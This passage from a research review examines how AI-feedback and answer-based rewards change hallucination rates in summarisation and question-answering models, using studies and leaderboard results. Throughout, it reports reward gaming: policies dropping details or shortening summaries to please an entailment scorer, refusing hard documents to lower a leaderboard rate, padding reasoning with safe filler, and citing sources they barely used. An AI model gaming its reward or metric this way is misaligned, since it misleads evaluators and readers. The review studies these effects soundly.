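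The same formula rewards leaving out true statements. If the entailment model gives a true claim a probability of only 95%, including the claim multiplies q by about 0.95. This raises the odds of leaving it out by a factor of 1.6 when α = 0.1 and 1.2 when α = 0.2. Real training doesn't reach the best possible policy, but Roit and colleagues saw this pattern in their results. The table shows models with 11 billion parameters. Three people judged each of 100 summaries, answering "no" if they saw even a slight fault.

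| Summaries | Fully supported, according to people | Salient, according to people | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 27.3% | 61.6% | 21.7 |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.2 | 39.0% | 70.6% | 20.1 |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.1 | 56.6% | 78.0% | 17.7 |
| BBC journalists | 23.6% | 62.6% | not given |

The weaker penalty doubled the share of fully supported summaries and shortened them by 18%. The researchers examined 60 cases in which the entailment model's classification of a summary changed during training with α = 0.2. In 27 of them, the policy had dropped a detail such as a time, a place or the reason for an arrest. In 13, it had replaced something specific with something broader, such as changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth" in a summary about two astronauts.

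People still found the shorter summaries more salient, meaning they captured the important points better. The dropped details may not have mattered much, or many may have been wrong. The summaries copied little from the articles. The share of each summary's words that also appeared in the article rose from 69% to 75%, but copied passages remained very short.

In one series of runs, a policy with 220 million parameters learned a cruder way to score well with the entailment model, by writing summaries about half as long as the journalists'. Policies with 770 million and 11 billion parameters kept their summaries close to the original length. Roit and colleagues suggest that the larger models could adapt to the new reward more flexibly, and that their fine-tuned versions, which the penalty compares them with, were more resistant to such changes.

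Copying was a greater problem for Choi and colleagues, who trained a summariser to prefer its own beam-search summaries to randomly sampled ones. One round of this training raised AlignScore on Reddit posts. In later rounds, the newly trained model wrote the next set of preferred summaries. Faithfulness kept rising, but the model copied more and more of the post. The beam-search summaries already tended to copy, and each round strengthened that tendency. In one example, the third-round summary was almost the same as the post's title.

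The rejected summaries have to differ enough from the preferred ones. When Choi and colleagues replaced the random samples with summaries made by always choosing the most probable next word, the two summaries in each pair were often nearly the same, and AlignScore fell from 89 to 52. The corrected clinical summaries must also have resembled their originals, yet training on them worked, perhaps because the differences were mostly about facts.

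The choice of labels can limit the loss of detail. In a separate test, Song and colleagues trained models on one quality at a time and measured the results automatically.

| Quality rewarded | Change in faithfulness | Change in completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness only | +7.8 points | −0.6 points |
| Completeness only | −1.8 points | +5.7 points |
| Concision only | +1.3 points | −9.0 points |

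Rewarding completeness alone made summaries less faithful, which fits the idea that a labeller favouring coverage may encourage invented details. Rewarding faithfulness alone barely reduced completeness. Training on the average of all three qualities raised both faithfulness and completeness without increasing copying.

In *HARPO*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that rewarding faithfulness alone did much more harm. They trained a detector that could also compare two responses for writing quality, and used it to reward Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in several ways. They then used the detector to judge the finished models' summaries of 831 documents. The last two columns are scores on a separate benchmark of general requests and creative writing.

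| Reward | Summaries flagged as hallucinated | General score | Creative-writing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 7.3% | 11.2 | 17.0 |
| Faithfulness only | 0.7% | 5.3 | 9.7 |
| Writing quality only | 24.3% | 11.5 | 43.4 |
| Average of the two | 3.7% | 5.6 | 28.8 |
| Writing quality rewarded only if nothing is flagged | 1.1% | 12.4 | 27.5 |

Rewarding only faithfulness made the summaries shorter and halved the model's general score. Rewarding only writing quality more than tripled the hallucination rate, and the summaries grew steadily longer during training. This second reward was based on an AI's preferences, with no check against a source, and used creative-writing prompts, where invention is welcome. It is therefore an extreme case, but it shows that AI-labelled training can greatly increase hallucination.

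The reward in the last row works like a gate. A response gets 1 point if the detector finds nothing unsupported, and only then can it get more for good writing. If the detector flags something, the response gets a penalty equal to the flagged share of its length. If the two rewards were averaged instead, a vivid invented detail could raise the writing score enough to offset the loss in faithfulness. The gate prevents this if the detector flags the invention.

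The model in the last row also trained mostly on creative writing at first and mostly on source-based tasks later. With the opposite order, the detector flagged 9.6% of summaries instead of 1.1%. The researchers ran each experiment only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

### Learning to satisfy the detector

A policy earns the same reward for removing an error as for rewording it so that the detector no longer flags it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their results are open to this objection, because they used the same detector to provide the reward and to measure the outcome. They did not have people check the summaries.

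On a standard test, their detector caught only 61% of the news summaries in which people had marked hallucinations. Suppose it catches the same share of the untrained model's hallucinated summaries and never raises a false alarm. A reported rate of 7.3% would then mean a true rate of 12.1%, with 4.7 percentage points missed by the detector. If training removed only errors the detector could catch, the true rate would have fallen only to about 5.5% when the reported rate fell to 0.7%. That would be a 90% reduction in the reported rate but a 55% reduction in the true rate, even if the policy never learned to disguise anything.

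After Roit and colleagues trained a policy with α = 0.1, the entailment model passed 94.7% of its summaries, but people found only 56.6% fully supported. A majority of the raters rejected 39 of the 100 summaries, and the researchers examined the phrases the raters had objected to. In 28 cases, the policy had added a small detail such as a name, number, place or job. One summary called a man named Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, although the article didn't give his job.

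The entailment model had accepted most of these summaries. The researchers suggest that it may have relied on information from its training instead of the article, since O'Malley really had been an ambassador.

Even so, the entailment model was already too lenient before training. It passed 63.9% of the supervised model's summaries, while human raters passed 27.3%, and training widened that gap only slightly.

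*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), a study of biographies and medical answers, allows a similar comparison. A model wrote ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people. GPT-3.5 split these into single claims, and a smaller model checked each claim against Wikipedia. In every pair of biographies of the same person, the one with the larger share of supported claims was labelled as preferred for DPO. The model wrote from memory rather than summarising a source, but the labels came from the same kind of check.

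For Llama 2 7B, false claims fell from 5.2 to 2.0 per biography, and true ones rose from 12.2 to 17.1, so the model made fewer errors even though it made more claims in total. Meta's chat version of Llama 2, which was trained on human preferences, produced 19.0 true claims and 6.4 false ones, though it also differed in other ways. The researchers also hired people to check texts from an earlier model, Llama 1, against Wikipedia.

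The next table compares automatic and human measurements before and after training. For Song and colleagues, it shows results for the model trained on sentence checks. In that study, human judges assessed a smaller sample than the detector did.

| What the percentage measures | Detector, before and after | People, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries that are fully supported (Roit and colleagues) | 63.9%, 94.7% | 27.3%, 56.6% |
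| Summary sentences that are supported (Song and colleagues) | 86.4%, 93.1% | 90.2%, 98.0% |
| True claims in biographies (Tian and colleagues) | 66.9%, 92.1% | 58.2%, 84.6% |
| True claims in medical answers (Tian and colleagues) | 53.4%, 80.6% | 66.2%, 83.8% |

Human raters confirmed an improvement in all four rows. In three of them, the gain they measured was about as large as the detector's, in percentage points. For medical answers, the raters measured a gain of 18 points, compared with the detector's 27. None of these policies appears to have succeeded mainly by exploiting its detector's mistakes. But a detector can still underestimate how many errors remain. Training removed 85% of the unsupported news summaries by the entailment model's count, but 40% by the raters' count.

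The human evidence for the method of Choi and colleagues is weaker. They chose 100 Reddit posts for which AlignScore rated one of two summaries much higher than the other. The higher-rated summary came from the model trained on automatic pairs for half of the posts, and from the model trained on human preferences for the other half. People chose the first model's summary 51% of the time, but the even split in the sample made a result near 50% likely, so the test does not show which model hallucinates less. It is better evidence about AlignScore, whose ratings matched people's choices on 69 of the 100 posts.

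### Where the preferred text comes from

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) showed that accurate preferred examples can still teach a model to invent things. When Llama 2 7B wrote biographies from memory, 39% of its claims were correct, compared with 55% when it could use a search tool. It therefore seemed sensible to prefer the biographies written with search.

Training on those pairs raised the number of false claims from 23.7 to 34.9 per biography and cut the share of correct claims from 36% to 24%. In a second version, the model wrote both biographies in each pair from memory, and an automatic fact-checker chose the better one. False claims then fell slightly, from 21.8 to 20.7 per biography, and the share of correct claims rose from 38% to 42%.

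The researchers think this happened because the looked-up biographies contained facts the model did not know. In their view, training the model to prefer these biographies taught it to state unfamiliar facts, and without the search tool it could only make them up. Kang and colleagues found something similar about fine-tuning on unfamiliar examples.

The same problem can arise in summarisation when the person who wrote the preferred summary knows things that aren't in the source, as Reddit posters and doctors often do. When Song and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to imitate human-written summaries, its faithfulness fell from 86% to 77%. The corrected clinical summaries avoid most of this risk, because the model wrote them itself from the notes and the detector had checked them.

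Lin and colleagues also measured how ordinary AI preferences affect accuracy. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on human-written answers, then had it judge its own responses to general requests, without a separate check on facts. After they trained it on these judgements with DPO, an automatic judge preferred its answers to the earlier model's 73% of the time. Its biographies became about a fifth longer. The number of true claims in them rose from 21.1 to 24.6, but the number of false claims rose more, from 26.8 to 35.0.

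Adding preference pairs chosen by a fact-checker brought the false claims down to 30.3. Replacing some of the human-written answers in the fine-tuning data with the model's own brought them down to 28.5, with 25.9 true claims. This version won 51% of comparisons with the model trained on ordinary AI preferences alone, so the gain in accuracy did not make its answers less appealing.

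## How often do current models add unsupported details, and does reasoning training make it worse?

Widely used commercial models still hallucinate when they summarise. On a leading public leaderboard in November 2025, the best model hallucinated in 3.3% of its summaries, and several well-known reasoning models did so in more than 10%. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Developers train them partly by rewarding correct final answers, a third source of feedback besides human and AI preferences. In some question-answering experiments, training with this reward made models' statements less faithful to their sources.

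### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara, the software company behind *FaithBench*, launched the current version of its leaderboard in November 2025. Each model summarises more than 7,700 documents on subjects such as law, medicine, sport and finance. The longest have 32,000 tokens, or roughly 24,000 words. About half are simple texts, such as a news article about panic attacks, and the rest are harder, such as a manual on how an electronic device starts up. The documents are not public, so developers cannot easily train on them.

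The instructions tell the model to use only the passage, infer nothing and keep the summary under a fifth of the passage's length. Vectara's detector, HHEM, then scores the summary from 0 to 1, and any summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

A model may also reply that it cannot summarise a document. These refusals don't count towards its hallucination rate, so a model could improve its rate by refusing difficult documents. For example, a model that hallucinates in 10 of 100 summaries has a rate of 10%. If five of those hallucinations came from the ten hardest documents, refusing those documents would lower its rate to 5 out of 90, or 5.6%. The leaderboard therefore also lists the share of documents each model summarised, and Vectara's chart of the best 25 models includes only those that summarised at least 95%.

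Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest hallucination rate when the leaderboard launched, at 3.3%. The much more capable Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Rates were higher for long and complex documents. They were also higher overall than on the previous leaderboard, but that one used 1,000 easier documents, so the increase doesn't mean that models had become less faithful. These figures describe the end of 2025, and developers have since released newer models.

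Summary length could explain some of the differences between models. Suppose 0.7% of a model's claims are unsupported, and one such claim is enough for HHEM to reject a summary. The model would then have a hallucination rate of 3.5% if it wrote five claims per summary and 13.1% if it wrote 20. That difference is nearly as large as the gap between Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3 Pro. The leaderboard lists average summary lengths, which can help readers judge whether length has affected the rates.

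With so many documents, chance has little effect on the results, and the standard error of a 10% rate is about 0.3 percentage points. Detector errors matter more than chance. They caused an earlier version of the leaderboard to misrank about a third of the pairs of models that Tamber and colleagues checked. Vectara also has a commercial interest in the results, because it sells HHEM and a tool for correcting hallucinations, both of which it advertises in its launch post.

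These rates can't show whether human or AI labels produce a more faithful summariser. Developers usually combine written examples, human preferences, AI preferences and rewards for correct answers, and seldom disclose the mixture. Their models also differ in size, pretraining data and writing style, any of which could affect the hallucination rate.

### Summaries in everyday use

Summaries in everyday use also contain errors. About 5% of Airbnb's model-written customer-support notes contained something untrue. In Xia and colleagues' audit of AI browsers, roughly 15% of summary sentences went beyond the news article, though few of these contained outright inventions. About 2% or 3% of sentences conflicted with the article.

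The two studies' rates are not comparable, since Airbnb counted whole notes and the browser audit counted sentences. The source material also differs. An AI browser can add correct background it learned in training to a news story, whereas a model writing support notes has little outside knowledge of the customer's case.

### Reasoning models and ordinary models

Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3*, published in early 2025, compares R1, a reasoning model, with V3, the ordinary model DeepSeek built it on. A second Vectara post, *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, gives HHEM's results for four such pairs on the older set of documents.

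| Ordinary model | Hallucination rate | Reasoning model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.9% | DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 3.0% | QwQ 32B Preview | 16.1% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | o1 | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.3% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.8% |

The reasoning model did worse in every pair, but only the DeepSeek and Qwen gaps are large. On 1,000 documents, the OpenAI rates correspond to 24 hallucinated summaries for the reasoning model and 15 for the other model, and the Google rates to 18 and 13. Either difference could be due to chance.

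Vectara also scored the DeepSeek and OpenAI models with the method from FACTS Grounding, Google's test of whether a model's answer stays within a document. The method averages the verdicts of several language models. Depending on the pair of judges, R1's rate was 3.1% to 4.4% and V3's was 2.0% to 3.0%. R1 was still worse, but by a much smaller margin. The order was reversed for the OpenAI models, where o1's rate was 0.9% to 1.4% and GPT-4o's was 1.4% to 1.9%. Vectara concluded that it was too early to say whether reasoning models hallucinate more in general.

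To test whether R1's written reasoning caused the unsupported details, Vectara gave V3 the reasoning that R1 had produced for each document and asked V3 to write the summary. V3's rate should have risen if the reasoning were the cause, but it fell slightly, from 3.9% to 3.3%. Telling V3 to think step by step lowered it to 1.5%. Something else about R1, probably its training, must therefore explain most of the gap between the two models. In Semafor's *DeepSeek hallucinates more than other AI models*, Vectara's Ofer Mendelevitch blames the fine-tuning, arguing that developers have to preserve a model's other abilities while they teach it to reason.

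### Correct additions

Many of R1's hallucinations were true details that the source text didn't contain. Given a short text about *Weekly Idol* and its hosts, R1 described it as a South Korean television show. It called the film *Rio* "animated", and it wrote "cannabis" where a news report mentioned only plants in a "grow house". *FaithBench* would class such additions as benign because a reader would accept them, but Vectara's instructions forbid them. Vectara calls this habit "overhelping".

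Five people checked 50 pairs of summaries, each pair consisting of one by R1 and one by V3 for the same document.

| Summaries out of 50 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| With a benign hallucination | 33 | 7 |
| With another kind of hallucination | 13 | 12 |
| Total with a hallucination | 46 | 19 |

The two models made almost the same number of non-benign errors. Vectara chose pairs in which HHEM had flagged one summary and passed the other, so these counts are not overall rates. Given the models' overall rates, R1 would have written the flagged summary in about four fifths or more of these pairs. That selection should make R1 look worse, so the near tie suggests that R1's extra hallucinations were mostly correct background.

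Adding unsupported details could do more harm in a summary of an anonymous Reddit post, where anything R1 added about the writer's background would be guesswork. Vectara did not test whether R1 adds such details.

An AI judge with a basic prompt missed most of these additions. When Vectara asked a language model whether each summary contained hallucinations, it agreed with the annotators on 7 of R1's 50 summaries (14%), so it caught at most 7 of the 46 that contained hallucinations. Agreement rose to 78% when the prompt told the judge to analyse each summary sentence by sentence. On V3's summaries, which contained fewer benign additions, the two prompts did about equally well, at 63% and 62%.

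This helps explain why the FACTS judges found a smaller gap between R1 and V3 than HHEM did. It also suggests that an AI labeller asked for a general opinion would do little to discourage correct but unsupported additions. HHEM agreed with the annotators on 88% of R1's summaries, but that comparison is biased in favour of Vectara's product, because HHEM's own verdicts determined which summaries were in the sample.

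Some newer reasoning models hallucinate less than ordinary ones. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives hallucination rates from FaithJudge, in which a language model judges each response after seeing human annotations of other responses to the same article. The FaithJudge leaderboard covers questions about articles as well as summaries.

| Model | Type | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
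| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Reasoning | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, later version | Reasoning | 9.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | Ordinary | 11.9% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Reasoning | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 15.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Ordinary | 16.4% |

GPT-4o had about a tenth of R1's hallucination rate on Vectara's older leaderboard, but it did worse than a later R1 here. The detector, documents, tasks and version of R1 all differ, and any of them could explain the reversal. Still, the result shows that models with reasoning training are not always less faithful than those without it.

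OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also reports that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models, especially when reasoning, although GPT-5's rate on Vectara's current leaderboard was above 10%. These findings are compatible because OpenAI defines a hallucination as a confident answer that is untrue, while Vectara also counts true statements that the source does not support.

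### Rewarding the final answer

To reward correct answers, developers need questions whose answers they already know, such as mathematics problems. The model writes its reasoning and an answer, and a program compares the answer with the correct one. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Neither a person nor an AI labeller has to read the reasoning.

A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model attempt each question several times. It then computes an "advantage" for each attempt i:

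A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes the words of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two of eight attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Every word in an attempt gets the same advantage, so training reinforces any invented statistic in a correct attempt and makes even accurate quotations from the source less likely if they appear in a wrong one.

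A text has no single correct summary to compare a model's output with, so developers can't apply this reward directly to ordinary summarisation. But a model may learn to rely on its memory or to guess while answering questions, and then do the same when it summarises. The experiments below measure the effect on question answering and reasoning, but not on summarisation.

In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) compared reasoning and ordinary models on three sets of questions designed to catch false beliefs or test whether a model recognises a false answer. The table gives the percentage of truthful or correct responses.

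| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.0 | 70.6 | 59.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.2 | 51.8 | 51.1 |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 62.6 | 53.1 |
| o1 | 62.4 | 70.2 | 56.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 36.7 | 38.4 | 32.0 |
| Qwen 7B trained on R1's reasoning | 6.9 | 11.6 | 3.1 |

R1 did worse than V3 on all three tests, but o1 did better than GPT-4o on all three. The small Qwen model's scores are hard to interpret. Guessing between HaluEval's two candidate answers would score about 50%, so the model's 11.6% suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. It was also trained to imitate R1's written reasoning, not through rewards for correct answers.

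Li and Ng offer three mathematical reasons why rewarding only the final answer could cause hallucinations. When correct answers are rare, most attempts get no reward, so the training signal is very noisy. If one answer in a hundred is correct, the signal's standard deviation is about ten times its average. The model must also keep trying varied answers to find one that is rewarded, which increases the risk of false statements. And if it always gives the same wrong answer, every attempt scores 0, so training doesn't change it. None of these reasons shows that such training specifically encourages details missing from a source.

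One remedy is to check each sentence of the reasoning against a reference text. A sentence scores 1 if the text implies it, −1 if the text contradicts it and 0 otherwise. Even in a correct attempt, training discourages contradicted sentences instead of reinforcing them. This training raised the Qwen2.5 7B base model's score on HaluEval from 48.0% to 83.0%.

This scoring scheme would do little to discourage an invented age. If the reference text gives no age, it neither implies nor contradicts the invented one, so the sentence scores 0 and keeps the advantage of the whole attempt. Li and Ng chose this rule to avoid punishing filler such as "Wait", but unsupported details also go unpunished under it.

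### Two methods called FaithRL

Two unrelated papers from February 2026 use the name FaithRL for methods that reward faithful reasoning steps. They give conflicting accounts of what happens without such a reward.

In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained small reasoning models to answer questions about a text supplied with each question. A language model then judged whether the text supported each final answer. The table shows the percentage of answers it judged faithful, averaged over five datasets.

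| Model | Before training | Answer-only reward | FaithRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B | 66.2% | 77.3% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 81.3% | 80.0% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 90.1% | 81.8% | 91.5% |

The answer-only reward made the first model's answers more faithful, hardly affected the second's and clearly harmed the third's. On one dataset of news questions, only 6% of the first model's reasoning traces were free of unsupported sentences before training, and this share fell further during training even as its final answers became more faithful. The measure is strict, since a single unsupported filler sentence makes a whole trace count as unfaithful. When Nie and colleagues counted only the steps that mattered to the answer, 39% of traces were faithful before training.

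A model's reasoning can affect its later answers even if readers never see it. The researchers had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on unsupported steps that had originally led to correct answers. The 1.5B model gave unfaithful answers to 59% of these questions, and the larger Qwen model to 49%. Ordinary questions would cause fewer errors, because the researchers wrote five questions for each case and kept the one that caused the most.

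Their method stops the model's reasoning at the first sentence that Vectara's HHEM flags, then has the model continue again from the text before that sentence. Training compares the two continuations and also rewards each supported sentence when the final answer is correct. The model could exploit this reward by repeating safe statements that added nothing, so the researchers also penalised repetition.

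*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) used questions that require several documents. For some questions, it removed a necessary document, so the right response was to decline to answer. Similarly, if a Reddit post doesn't give the writer's age, a faithful summary leaves it out.

In this experiment, the answer-only reward did not clearly make the reasoning worse. Qwen2.5 7B's share of supported steps did not meaningfully improve during that training, while FaithRL raised it from 51.4% to 82.5%. The answer-only reward slightly reduced wrong answers, from 16.2% to 14.4% of questions on average, and FaithRL reduced them to 7.3%. About 82% to 83% of responses were correct with either method.

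Much of FaithRL's reduction in wrong answers came from discouraging guesses. Let x₀ be the share of questions the model answers correctly before training, and y₀ the share it gets wrong. A correct response scores y₀, a wrong one scores −x₀, and wrongly declining scores 0. The Qwen model started at 59.2% correct and 16.3% wrong on the training dataset, so answering an answerable question has a higher expected score than declining only if the model's chance of being right is above 0.592 / (0.592 + 0.163), or 78%. This scoring alone lowered the average rate of wrong answers from 14.4% to 8.8%, while checking the reasoning steps alone lowered it only to 12.0%.

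### Correct answers with invented support

The clearest case of harm is in medicine. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B to search medical documents, answer a question and list the evidence for its answer with citations. They first fine-tuned it on examples whose claims had passed an automatic check, then trained it further with different rewards. Each result is an average over three training runs.

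| Training | Correct answers | Claims without valid support |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 69.6% | 16.5% |
| Answer-only reward | 74.6% | 31.8% |
| Answer and faithfulness rewards | 75.1% | 4.7% |

The answer-only reward made the model more accurate while nearly doubling the share of unsupported claims. GPT-5.5 judged the claims for 800 questions, and physicians who checked its work found the same pattern. The measure also counts claims without a citation as unsupported, so some of the increase may come from missing citations rather than invented facts. But GPT-5.5's separate rating of factual support also fell, from 3.25 to 2.82 out of 5.

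Chen and colleagues then replaced the documents each model had found with irrelevant ones. Accuracy fell by 17 points for the model trained with both rewards but by only 5 for the one trained on answers alone. The answer-only model had evidently learned to answer mostly from memory and to cite documents it had hardly used. It could do this partly because it chose its own evidence, whereas a summariser has to work from the text it receives.

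The successful reward gives credit for a correct answer only if an entailment model scores every claim above 0.7 when checking it against the cited documents. Yu and colleagues used a similar condition for summaries. If four claims each score 0.95, the answer earns 1 point for being correct and 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 for faithfulness. If one of the four scores 0.1, the answer earns nothing for being correct and loses 0.25 points. When the researchers kept the faithfulness reward but gave credit for every correct answer, even if some claims failed the check, 12.8% of claims lacked valid support.

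An overall quality score would have hidden the fall in factual support. GPT-5.5 rated the answers on correctness, relevance, consistency, factual support and overclaiming. After training with the answer-only reward, the average of the five ratings rose from 3.42 to 3.65, because gains in correctness, relevance and consistency outweighed that fall.
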